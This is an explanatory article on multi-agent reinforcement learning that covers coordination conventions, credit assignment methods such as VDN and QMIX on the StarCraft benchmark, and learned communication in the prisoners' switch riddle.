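# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for coordination, communication and task division, and its limits with human partners

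## How several agents learn at once

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is any program that takes in observations and picks actions, and it may control a unit in a strategy game, a hand of cards, a car, or one part of a larger job. The agents may all work for one score, compete, or have interests that partly overlap and partly conflict. Most of the learning methods come from single-agent reinforcement learning, and much of the vocabulary comes from game theory. Unlike in the single-agent case, the value of an action depends on what the other agents do, and those agents are also learning.

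### From one agent to a team

With one agent, the world is at each moment in some state. The agent takes an action, the world passes to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that the designer of the task has attached to what happened. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from what it has observed. Nobody shows it the right action. It tries things, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever brought more reward over the whole run, since a move that costs something now can pay off later. The quantity to maximise is the return,

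G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps late counts as 8.1.) Many algorithms estimate, for each state and action, the return that will follow. The best known is Q-learning. After every step it moves the old estimate a little way towards the reward just received plus the best estimate available at the next state. If the agent can see the state and the rules of the world stay put, these estimates converge on the true values under mild conditions.

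The standard model for a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions. "Partially observable" means that an agent may not see the whole state, and "decentralised" means that each agent must act on its own information. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the model element by element, and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example small enough to specify completely. Two rescuers are searching for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that points to the correct door 80% of the time, and must choose a door without consulting the other.

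| Element | Meaning | In the rescue problem |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Who acts | Two rescuers |
| States | The ways the world can be, with starting probabilities | Victim left or victim right, half each |
| Actions | What each agent can do; one action per agent makes a joint action | Enter left, enter right |
| Transition function | The probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | None needed: the problem ends after one move |
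| Reward function | One number for the whole team, given the state and the joint action | 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, a penalty if they split up |
| Observations | What each agent can see | Signal left, signal right |
| Observation function | The probability of each observation | Each signal correct with probability 0.8 |
| Horizon and discount | How long a run lasts and how much later rewards count | One step |

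A policy in this model maps an agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy for each agent. Because all agents receive the same reward, some joint policy is best for all of them.

With a penalty of 2 for splitting up, the rescuers do best by following their signals. Both are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time and they split in the remaining 32%, for an expected score of 6.4 − 0.4 − 0.64 = 5.36. If the penalty rises to 20 and the signals stay equally accurate, the same behaviour has an expected score of −0.4. The best plan is then to ignore the signals and always enter one fixed door, for an expected score of 0. A controller who saw both signals would average 6 with either penalty.

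If each agent has its own reward function, the Dec-POMDP becomes a Markov game (strictly, a partially observable one, since the agents still have private observations). This is the usual model for mixed motives, where the agents' rewards partly overlap and partly conflict. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), for example, every agent learns a policy that maximises its own discounted reward. Two drivers at a junction are in such a game because both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. In general, no joint policy is best for every agent, since what suits one driver may hurt the other. The agents can still reach an equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. A game can have many equilibria, worth different amounts to different agents, and the model gives no way to choose among them.

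### Why it is harder than learning alone

The obvious approach is to let each agent run Q-learning on its own and treat the others as part of the environment. Researchers were trying this by the early 1990s. Garrido-Merchán explains that the approach is sound when the other agents' policies are fixed, because the remaining agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. If the others are also learning, its environment keeps changing, which is called non-stationarity, and Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies. Independent Q-learning may never converge. Amato says it is an open question which assumptions would make it converge, though he adds that the method can perform well in practice.

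The damage can be seen in a small game where two agents each pick one of three actions, and both receive the reward that a table lists for that pair of actions.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Early in training, each agent's partner is still trying actions at random. A averages −3.33 against such a partner, B averages −4.67 and C averages 1.33, so both agents learn to play C. They settle on 4 points when 10 were available, and neither can improve on this alone, since an agent that switches from C while the other stays gets 0. Each agent's estimates were correct for the partner it had at the time. One remedy is to let estimates rise faster than they fall, because a bad result may only mean that the partner was experimenting. This works less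 well when bad results come from randomness in the environment, because the agent cannot tell the two causes apart.

A single agent that cannot see the state can summarize its history as a set of probabilities over possible states and act on those. An agent with a partner must also predict what the partner will do, which depends on what the partner has seen, and the partner must predict the agent's actions in the same way. For one agent that sees everything, the time needed to find an optimal policy grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For one agent with a partial view, it grows roughly exponentially, and for a Dec-POMDP the growth is, in Amato's words, "essentially doubly exponential". These are worst cases, and practical methods aim for good policies when optimal ones are infeasible to compute.

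Another problem is the number of joint actions, which multiplies with every agent added. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, and ten such agents have ten billion. Choosing one agent's action at a time, based on the choices already made, reduces the five-agent case to 50 options. But each agent must then know what the earlier ones chose, so the team needs either a central controller or a working communication channel when it acts.

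### Training together, acting apart

Most current methods compromise by using centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which usually happens in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use any information, including every agent's observations and actions, the other agents' policies and the true state of the world. Once training ends, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato calls this the most common arrangement in the field. To his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it, so he includes any method that trains with information the agents will lack later.

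One family of these methods combines separate estimates for each agent into an estimate of the whole team's return, so that each agent can later choose its own best action without help. Another trains a critic, a network that estimates the return using every agent's information and is no longer needed after training. In both cases, the extra information helps with credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the team's reward. A critic that takes in all the agents' actions is also less affected by non-stationarity, because the other agents' behaviour is among its inputs.

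The arrangement assumes that agents that will act together have also trained together. This is a safe assumption for a squad of game units controlled by one company's software, but it is false for a car that meets another company's car or a person.

### Partners from another training run

Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, and cross-play means testing it with partners that somebody trained separately. Both come down to a simple calculation. Write J(x, y) for the expected return when policy x takes the first seat and policy y the second. Training run A produces a pair of policies, A₁ and A₂, and run B produces B₁ and B₂. The self-play return of run A is J(A₁, A₂). The cross-play return of the two runs, as Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define it, swaps the partners and averages over the seats:

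½ [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

Agents can score much higher in self-play than with partners from separate training runs. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left or right, as long as both do the same. Each training run settles on one of the two at random and scores perfectly in self-play, but robots from separate runs crash half the time. Each run has learnt a convention, an arbitrary but shared way of acting that works only if all partners follow it. Self-play scores don't reveal the problem, because both runs have found an optimal solution.

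This weakness does not arise in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which helps explain why self-play did so well in chess, Go and poker. In these games, every optimal policy gets the same result against an optimal opponent, and at least as good a result against a weaker one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate the difference from cooperative games with two small game trees. In the competitive tree, the program plans for the worst case and chooses the branch that guarantees 3 points, then gets 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative tree, it expects the human to pick the best option, so it chooses a branch that could yield 8. The human errs again, and both get 1, the lowest score in the tree.

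Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without having practised together. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) ask which learning rule designers should agree on beforehand if they build agents independently and those agents will have to act together in situations nobody can yet specify. The designers may share the rule but not the policies it produces. The unfamiliar partner is therefore another designer's agent that was also built to work with strangers, whereas a human partner has not agreed to any learning rule.

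The usual test is cross-play between runs of one algorithm that differ only in their random starting point. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls a high score on this test necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. An algorithm whose own runs cannot work together is unlikely to work with outsiders, but two runs of one algorithm are so similar that success between them is weak evidence that they would work with anyone else.

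### The lever game

Hu and colleagues use a one-move game to show how much the two kinds of score can differ. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, both receive its reward; otherwise they get nothing. When every lever has a reward of 1, the players can do no better than pick at random. They match one time in ten, so their expected reward is 0.1.

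If one lever pays 0.9 and the other nine still pay 1, a pair that trains together always settles on one of the nine better levers and earns a self-play return of 1. A second training run also settles on one of the nine, but not necessarily the same one. The two runs match with probability one in nine, so the average cross-play return is about 0.11.

An agent paired with a stranger cannot predict which of the nine levers that pay 1 its partner will choose, because nothing distinguishes them. The lever that pays 0.9 is unique, so two agents that both reason this way will choose it and receive 0.9 every time. This is 0.1 less than they could earn with their own copies, but about eight times what they would average with each other by guessing among the nine. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, self-play agents reached 1.0 in training but failed with separately trained partners. Agents trained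 by Other-Play, which shuffles the partner's labels during training, scored 0.9 in both settings.

The worse lever, which pays 0.9, is the right choice only if the stranger reasons the same way. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would pick at random among the other nine levers, and would be right to, because none of those agents chooses the 0.9 lever. If the stranger chooses the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, the 0.9 lever has an expected payoff of 0.9p and any other lever (1 − p)/9. The 0.9 lever is therefore the better choice when p exceeds about 11%. If it paid only 0.2, the threshold would rise to about 36%.

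The reasoning also assumes that the levers carry no marks that both players can read. People often rely on such marks, as in the economist Thomas Schelling's puzzle about where to look for a friend lost in New York. Language models use them too, which can help or hurt coordination. Hayler and colleagues had models write programs for a game in which one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a big red arrow marked another. Players could coordinate on either lever. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs, and the other models varied between the two, so independently written programs often failed to coordinate. Chirra and colleagues got much better coordination, in harder games, from a newer generation of models that could test and revise their code.

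Both players must also know the same payoffs. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) drops that assumption in a three-lever version of the game, where each player sees the payoffs with separate random errors and choosing different levers loses 2 points. The lever that stands out to one player may look ordinary to the other. Colleagues face much the same problem when they must agree on their next project and each has a private estimate of what it would bring.

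### What to ask of each system

The lever game is simple enough to illustrate three questions that also apply to larger systems: who the partner was in training, who set the objective, and how closed the setting was. In self-play, the partner was a copy of the agent. It can also be a varied population of other programs, a model fitted to recordings of human play, or a language model acting as a user, and each of these differs from a person in its own way. Somebody set the payoffs on the levers in advance and both players could see them, but a person who wants help may not have decided what they want, let alone put a number on it. With two players, ten levers and one move, the game also leaves no room for newcomers, unforeseen actions or rule changes, all of which are common on a public road.

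## StarCraft: learning to act together from one team reward

In the strategy game StarCraft II, each player normally gathers resources, builds an army and commands all of it in battle. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) keeps only the fighting and makes each unit on one side a separate learning agent, while the game's built-in script controls the enemy. The benchmark, known as SMAC, has 14 battle scenarios, or maps, with 2 to 27 learning agents. It became a popular test of centralised training with decentralised execution.

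A unit can see to a range of 9 and shoot to a range of 6. For each friend or enemy in view, it receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type. It cannot tell a teammate out of sight from a dead one. At each step the unit can stop, move in one of four directions or attack an enemy within shooting range. During training, the learning algorithm also receives the position and condition of every unit on the map.

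The team shares one reward. It earns points for damage, 10 more for each kill and 200 for winning, scaled down so that the most it can earn in a battle is about 20. To win, the units need techniques that human players practise. In focus fire, they attack one enemy together until it dies. In kiting, they make the enemy chase them while staying far enough ahead to take little damage. On a map called corridor, six Zealots must block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings cannot surround them.

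### Credit assignment

Suppose three of five marines kill an enemy while the fourth shoots at something else and the fifth walks away. All five receive the same reward of 10 points. Independent Q-learning then raises the fifth marine's estimate of the value of walking away. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call such rewards spurious in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*.

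Treating the whole team as a single agent avoids this, but the number of joint actions is huge, and one player can learn to leave the work to another. For example, if one of two footballers is the better scorer, the team does worse whenever the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. Sunehag and colleagues call this the lazy agent problem and found it in simple two-player mazes, where one agent did all the work.

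Their alternative, value decomposition networks (VDN), trains the agents together as follows:

1. Each agent's network takes in that agent's own history and outputs a number for every action it could take.
2. The algorithm adds up the numbers for the actions that the agents actually took: Q_tot = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₙ.
3. It compares this sum with the usual Q-learning target, which is the team reward plus the discounted best Q_tot at the next step.
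4. It adjusts all the networks at once to shrink the difference.

VDN isn't told which agent earned a reward. It learns to give higher numbers to actions that tend to precede reward whatever the teammates do than to actions that make no difference. In a game called Fetch, two agents earned their team 3 points for picking up an object and 5 for delivering it. Although the points always went to the team, each agent's number largely came to track its own pick-ups and deliveries. Across seven tasks, VDN did much better than independent learners or a single central agent. On the hardest Fetch map, however, the laziness problem persisted unless the agents also shared network weights.

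### From a sum to a monotonic mix

Once training ends, each agent simply takes the action with its own highest number. This is only sensible if those separate choices together form the joint action with the highest Q_tot. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named this condition individual-global-max, or IGM:

argmax Q_tot(a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(aₙ))

A sum always meets the IGM condition, because raising any term raises the total. IGM also reduces the computation needed for training. With ten agents and ten actions each, the algorithm finds the best of the ten billion joint actions by checking only 100 numbers.

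But in many tasks, the team's value cannot be written as a sum of one value per agent. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a two-step game. Agent 1 first picks one of two payoff tables, and then both agents choose A or B. The safe table gives the team 7 for every combination. The risky one gives 8 if both choose B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. In a sum, agent 2's switch from A to B must add the same amount whatever agent 1 does, but in the risky table it adds 1 if agent 1 chooses A and 7 if agent 1 chooses B. VDN's closest fit estimated the 8 as about 6.5, so agent 1 picked the safe table and the team got 7.

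Rashid and colleagues' own method, QMIX, got the 8. It replaces the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, which may combine the agents' numbers in any way as long as Q_tot never falls when one of them rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a

Any such monotonic mix still satisfies IGM. QMIX keeps the mix monotonic by restricting the mixing network's weights to zero or above. Other networks compute those weights from the full state of the battle, so an agent's number can matter more in some situations than in others. A healer's number, for instance, could matter more when its teammates are wounded. The units don't need the mixing network after training.

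Samvelyan and colleagues compared these methods with COMA, which assigns credit differently. COMA trains a central critic and uses it to estimate how much better an agent's action was than the alternatives, with the teammates' actions held fixed. The comparison also included a scripted rule that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy. The figures for the learning methods are median win rates, in per cent, near the end of training.

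| Battle | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Stalkers and 3 Zealots on each side | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 | 90 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 | 42 |
| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings on each side | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 43 |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Mixed team of 10 against 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
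| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings (corridor) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

QMIX was the best method overall, with its clearest lead on large or mixed teams, but independent learners had the highest win rate in the Zergling and Baneling battle.

### Where a monotonic mix goes wrong

QMIX cannot exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Son and colleagues used this payoff table to show what can follow:

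| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Playing A is like charging the enemy, which works if both agents do it but is disastrous for an agent that does it alone. If agent 2 plays A, agent 1 should too, because the reward is then 8 instead of −12. If agent 2 plays B, agent 1 should avoid A. A monotonic mix can't represent both facts, because it must rank agent 1's actions in the same order whatever agent 2 does.

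Son and colleagues trained QMIX on this table while both agents acted at random, so it saw all nine cells equally often. Agent 1 learned values of −1.02 for A, 0.11 for B and 0.10 for C, and agent 2 learned −0.92, 0.00 and 0.01. Agent 1 therefore chose B and agent 2 chose C, which gave the team 0. VDN's agents also chose a pair worth 0.

QMIX valued the best cell, whose reward is 8, at −8.08. With A ranked last, the mixing network cannot value this cell above the four others in its row and column, which each have a reward of −12. Its closest fit therefore gives all five cells their average, (8 − 4 × 12)/5 = −8.

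However, the constraint alone does not force this outcome, because a monotonic mix could also rank A first by valuing the corner at 8 and the other eight cells at −6. Its total squared error would be 288, lower than the 320 of the fit that QMIX approached. The trouble probably starts earlier in training. *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (2023) treats an agent's number for an action as an average over what its teammates might do. If that is right, QMIX can fail in the same way as the independent learners in the earlier three-action game. Against a random partner, A averages −5.33 and B averages −4, so learning moves toward the poorer fit.

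QTRAN, a method from Son and colleagues, learns an unrestricted estimate of the joint action's value alongside a sum of individual numbers, and penalises the sum if the two don't peak at the same joint action. It found the 8. QPLEX, another more flexible design, could find it too, and fits the table almost perfectly according to *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020). In StarCraft this flexibility helped little at first. Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN barely beat independent learners on fairly easy maps, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising its penalties.

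### The surprise of multi-agent PPO

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a standard single-agent algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. After a batch of play, it compares the return that followed each action with the return a critic predicted. It then makes actions that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely. To keep learning stable, PPO limits each update. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow range around 1 (commonly 0.8 to 1.2), pushing it further out doesn't improve the training objective. In multi-agent PPO, each unit acts on its own observations, but the critic receives information about the whole battle during training. In independent PPO, the critic gets only the unit's own observations.

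Neither version has a special mechanism for credit assignment. When a battle goes better than the critic predicted, training makes all the units' recent actions slightly more likely, whether or not they helped, so PPO can identify the useful ones only by averaging over many battles. PPO also learns only from games that the current policy has just played, whereas QMIX keeps reusing old ones. COMA has the same limitation, and Samvelyan and colleagues took its poor scores as evidence that methods that reuse old games learn more efficiently. Both limitations were good reasons to expect PPO to do badly.

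*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) described multi-agent PPO and QMIX as the two leading algorithms on SMAC. Researchers had reported near-perfect win rates on most maps, and strong results from independent learners too. Better tuning had improved QMIX, and value-based methods now did well even on maps where nothing had worked in 2019. The original ranking therefore probably depended a good deal on tuning, so it is weak evidence that a team needs an explicit way to divide credit.

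### Winning without looking

Ellis and colleagues suspected that teams could also get high scores in SMAC by memorising a sequence of moves, because a given map always starts with the same units in the same places and the enemy follows a script. To test this, they trained policies that could see only which unit they controlled and how many steps had passed.

On four maps, a multi-agent PPO team restricted in this way did as well as one with full observations. On others, including 27 Marines against 30, it did clearly worse but still won often. QMIX, tested on the maps that PPO had not completely solved, also learned to win some of these without observations. At least one of the two algorithms learned a good policy from the step count on all but four maps, one of which was corridor. The units had learned real tactics, such as focus fire, but on most maps they could carry them out from memory.

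Hidden information hardly mattered in SMAC either. Ellis and colleagues argue that a task needs decentralised agents only if one agent sees something that is relevant to another agent's choice and that the other can neither see nor infer. This rarely happens in SMAC, because units start close together and can see further than they can shoot.

Their replacement, SMACv2, randomizes each battle's starting positions and draws each team at random from three unit types of one race. In some battles the two armies mirror each other across the map, and in others the enemy surrounds the team. Units also have sight and attack ranges closer to those of the real game. Policies can no longer rely on fixed unit types and starting positions, and those that see only the step count fail on every map.

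In Ellis and colleagues' first results, after 10 million training steps, the algorithms won roughly half their battles against armies of equal size and very few against larger armies, especially in battles of 20 against 23. QMIX was usually a little ahead of multi-agent PPO, which was still improving on several maps when training stopped. Multi-agent and independent PPO performed nearly identically, so the critic's view of the whole battle seems to have added little. Despite its flexibility, QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps. These 2022 baselines are better evidence of how much the old maps overstated the algorithms' abilities than of what is possible now.

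In a harder variant, only the first unit to spot an enemy can ever see it. In battles of six units against five, the team of six did far worse under this rule than when every unit could see every enemy in range. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) uses StarCraft tasks in which the team may belong to any of the three races, so the agents must explore to find out what kind of battle they are in.

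### Dropping the constraint

Hu, Cui and colleagues, in *Beyond Monotonicity* (2026), remove the monotonicity rule from QMIX and let the mixing network combine the agents' numbers in any way. The danger is that the network can learn the right value for every joint action while the agents' individual numbers favour the wrong actions. For example, it could learn to give a higher joint value when the number for A is low.

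Hu, Cui and colleagues prove that how serious this danger is depends on how the agents explore, at least in one-move games with a single best joint action and under some conditions on the network. If the agents act at random, learning can stop at a misleading solution as easily as at a correct one. If they mostly take the action with the highest number, misleading solutions become unstable, and a small shift towards the better action grows until the agents switch to it. Solutions that satisfy IGM are stable. On a version of the payoff table with 12 in the corner, the unrestricted method learned all nine values and chose the best pair, while QMIX again chose a pair worth 0.

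The method also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three of the original StarCraft maps. Two of these, including corridor, are among the four that policies given only the step count could not learn, so memorised moves are unlikely to explain the gain. But removing the constraint was not enough by itself. In a further test in *Beyond Monotonicity*, QMIX with only this change did very poorly on one of the hardest maps. The method also needed a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and a training target based on the team's actual next action rather than the best available one. On two other maps, the full method was no better than QMIX. All the StarCraft tests used the old maps, so how well the method works with SMACv2's random teams remains an open question.

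### What a win rate is evidence of

Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use simulators for two purposes and often fail to say which. The first is to solve the simulator itself, for example to find the strongest Go player. Any method that helps is then legitimate, including running many copies at once, jumping back to a chosen state and throwing away failed attempts. The second is to use the simulator as a proxy for learning in deployment, where an agent has one world, cannot rewind it and bears the consequences of its mistakes as it learns. An algorithm can look good for one purpose and bad for the other; one algorithm learned a small arcade game quickly with 128 parallel copies but much more slowly with a single copy.

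Their argument concerns reinforcement learning in general, but it fits SMAC well. Samvelyan and colleagues motivate the benchmark with self-driving cars and autonomous drones, which suggests that it is a proxy for real-world tasks, but their scoring rules suit a simulator to be solved. Every 10,000 steps they pause training, switch off exploration and play 32 test battles. The many battles that the team loses while learning don't count against it. A near-perfect win rate therefore shows that an algorithm can find a winning policy for that map, but it is little evidence of whether the units could learn while doing a real task.

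Drones could instead be trained in simulation and deployed with the finished policy, so that they don't crash while learning. Vandergrift and colleagues treat this as a separate use, which requires a simulator that closely matches the real task. StarCraft was not intended to be such a simulator.

The benchmark also makes teamwork easier because teammates always learn together. In the original experiments they shared one network, with an ID number to tell them apart. The values an agent learns under VDN or QMIX are meaningful only in combination with its teammates' values, and Rashid and colleagues note that they do not estimate a return by themselves. IGM therefore guarantees nothing about playing with a unit from another training run or with a human. No humans play on either side, and the designers defined success in advance, including the points for each kill. The units cannot send each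 other messages, so one that spots an enemy can alert its teammates only through its movements.

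## The prisoners' switch riddle: learning to send messages

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a separate channel for messages, which the StarCraft units lacked, and left them to work out what the messages should mean. One of their tests was a well-known riddle. A warden locks a hundred prisoners in isolated cells. Each day he picks a prisoner at random, possibly one he has picked before, and takes that prisoner to a room with a light bulb and a switch. The prisoner sees whether the light is on, may flip the switch, and may announce that all the prisoners have now been in the room. The warden frees everyone if the announcement is true and has them all executed if it is false. The prisoners can agree on a plan before the first day, but after that the switch is their only way to communicate.

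An earlier paper by the same team, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), describes a solution that works if the prisoners have unlimited time. They can appoint one prisoner as the counter. Every other prisoner turns the switch on once, and only the counter turns it off. After turning it off 99 times, the counter makes the announcement.

The learning agents faced smaller versions with a deadline of six days for three prisoners and ten days for four. The team's shared reward is 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if nobody makes one in time. With three prisoners, all three visit by day six in 74% of games, so the best possible average is 0.74. A team that ignores the switch and always announces on the last day would average 0.48. The counter plan needs at least four visits in the right order, so it would often miss the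 deadline.

Nobody tells the agents what "on" and "off" should mean. On any day, an agent observes one of three things: it is in its cell, in the room with the light on, or in the room with the light off. It has up to four options, because it sets the switch and decides whether to announce. Foerster and colleagues calculate that over ten days this allows 4^88,572 different policies for a single prisoner. Random exploration is unlikely to find a good policy among so many, especially because a useful message brings a reward only if the receiver already responds to it correctly. If the receiver doesn't, the sender learns to stop sending it.

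### A message as one more action

Foerster and colleagues' first method, reinforced inter-agent learning, treats a message like any other action. Each agent uses a network with a memory, which it needs to track whether it has already been in the room. The network outputs one set of Q-values for ordinary actions and another for messages, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest values. Q-learning then adjusts both sets of values using the team's reward. The agents can have separate networks or share one.

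The sender's only feedback is the team's reward, which can be too little to learn from. Suppose two agents each see a random bit. Agent 1 sends a one-bit message, agent 2 picks one of two actions, and the right action depends on both bits. Until agent 2 has learned to use the messages, it is right half the time whatever agent 1 sends. Both messages then earn the same average reward, so the reward doesn't teach agent 1 to report its bit.

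### Error signals through the channel

In differentiable inter-agent learning, the sender also gets feedback from the receiver's network. Training works as follows:

1. The sender's network outputs a real number, m, alongside its Q-values.
2. This number passes, with some noise, straight into the receiver's network, which uses it to estimate the value of the receiver's actions.
3. The algorithm compares the receiver's estimate with the usual Q-learning target and computes the error.
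4. Backpropagation, the standard way of tracing an error back through a network, works out whether a slightly higher or lower message would have reduced it.
5. The algorithm continues back into the sender's network and adjusts its weights accordingly.

In the two-bit game, this correction depends on what agent 2 saw and did, so it doesn't average out to zero as the reward does. Foerster and colleagues compare the correction to the quick nonverbal cues that show a speaker whether a listener is following. It requires centralised training, since one program must have access to both networks.

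A switch has two positions, so the real number must eventually become a single bit. Foerster and colleagues handle this with a unit that works differently in training and in use:

In training: m̂ = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + n)), where n is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

In use: m̂ = 1 if m > 0, otherwise 0

The agents can't simply round the message during training. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) explains that a rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so no useful error signal can pass back through it. The smooth curve lets the signal through, and the noise prepares the messages for rounding. At σ = 2, the setting for the riddle, noise of one standard deviation either way turns a message of 0.5 into 0.18 or 0.92, while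 a message of 10 arrives as almost exactly 1 in both cases. The sender therefore learns to output large positive or negative numbers, which lose little when rounded. Without the noise, messages in the riddle stayed bunched in the middle.

One drawback is that receivers are trained on fractions but get only zeros and ones after training. Vanneste and colleagues tried a variant that sends zeros and ones during training too, and uses the smooth curve only for the error signal. None of the five methods they compared was best in every environment, but the original unit and this variant were among the three most consistent.

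### What the prisoners learned

Foerster and colleagues sampled 1,000 games and drew up a decision tree to find out what code the three prisoners had learned with the differentiable method. After day two, "off" means that one prisoner has visited so far and "on" means that two have. The switch needs no setting for three, because the third visitor ends the game.

| From day three | Light off | Light on |
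|---|---|---|
| **First visit** | Turn it on | Announce |
| **Has visited before** | Leave it off | Leave it on |

The visitor on day two needs no message, because there has been only one earlier visit and the visitor remembers whether it was their own. From then on, the third prisoner to visit makes the announcement on arrival, which gives the team the best possible average. The code is a convention, since it would work equally well if "on" and "off" swapped meanings. But a prisoner who had learned the reverse code would see the light on after two prisoners had visited, think only one had, and fail to announce.

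With three prisoners, both methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 games, with or without a shared network, and did far better than agents that could not communicate. Differentiable learning with a shared network was the fastest. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review written as coursework, report that it took about 1,000 games, compared with 20,000 for the method in the team's earlier paper.

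With four prisoners, differentiable learning with a shared network again performed best, while reinforced learning with separate networks did no better than having no switch. One bit cannot distinguish between one, two and three earlier visitors. Agents trained with the earlier method typically used the bit to tell two from three, and announced too soon about 5% of the time.

The methods differed more in a game where two agents each see a handwritten digit and must name the other's. They can exchange four one-bit messages before they answer. Reinforced learning failed, but agents trained with differentiable learning developed a binary code for the ten digits.

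All these agents have a channel that is always open. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023), agents have to look for one first. In their maze, the sender knows which of two exits is correct, the receiver is in another room, and messages only get through from working phone booths. The agents first earn a bonus for reaching places where the sender's actions can change what the receiver observes. They then develop a code by differentiable learning. This method did better than existing algorithms, but it needs a simulator to calculate the bonus.

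### Whether anyone is listening

A decision tree of the whole game is feasible for three prisoners but not for most tasks. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, propose two simpler questions. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observed or what it does. Positive listening means that a message changes how the receiver behaves. One common measure of signalling, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

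SC = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

It is zero if the message reveals nothing about the action.

Lowe and colleagues found that agents can learn to signal even when their messages cannot influence their partner. They used a game with mixed motives. In each round, two agents saw new random payoffs for both of them, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. With two actions each, speaker consistency reached 0.20, and one agent's messages clearly indicated its next move. When the researchers repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before the partner saw it, speaker consistency was still 0.20.

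Even when messages got through, the agents rarely listened to them. When the researchers changed only the message, the partner's choice of action barely moved in 89% of the two-action games and in nearly all the larger ones. The sender's move was already about as predictable from the payoffs as from the message. The signals were a by-product of the network's design, in which the same hidden layers fed both the action and the message. Layers that had learned to separate situations by the best action also produced different messages for them, even when the message output was untrained. When the researchers gave messages their own network, speaker consistency fell to 0.03.

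To test whether an agent listens, Lowe and colleagues recommend changing the message it receives while keeping the situation otherwise identical. Averages over many situations can miss listening, because the best response to the same message may vary with the payoffs. Blocking the channel after training is also unreliable, since a network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. A better comparison is to train a second team without a channel, as the earlier riddle paper did by disabling the switch. The two teams scored the same for about 3,500 games, after which only the team with a working switch improved enough to beat the last-day announcement. That difference is good evidence that the prisoners both signalled and listened.

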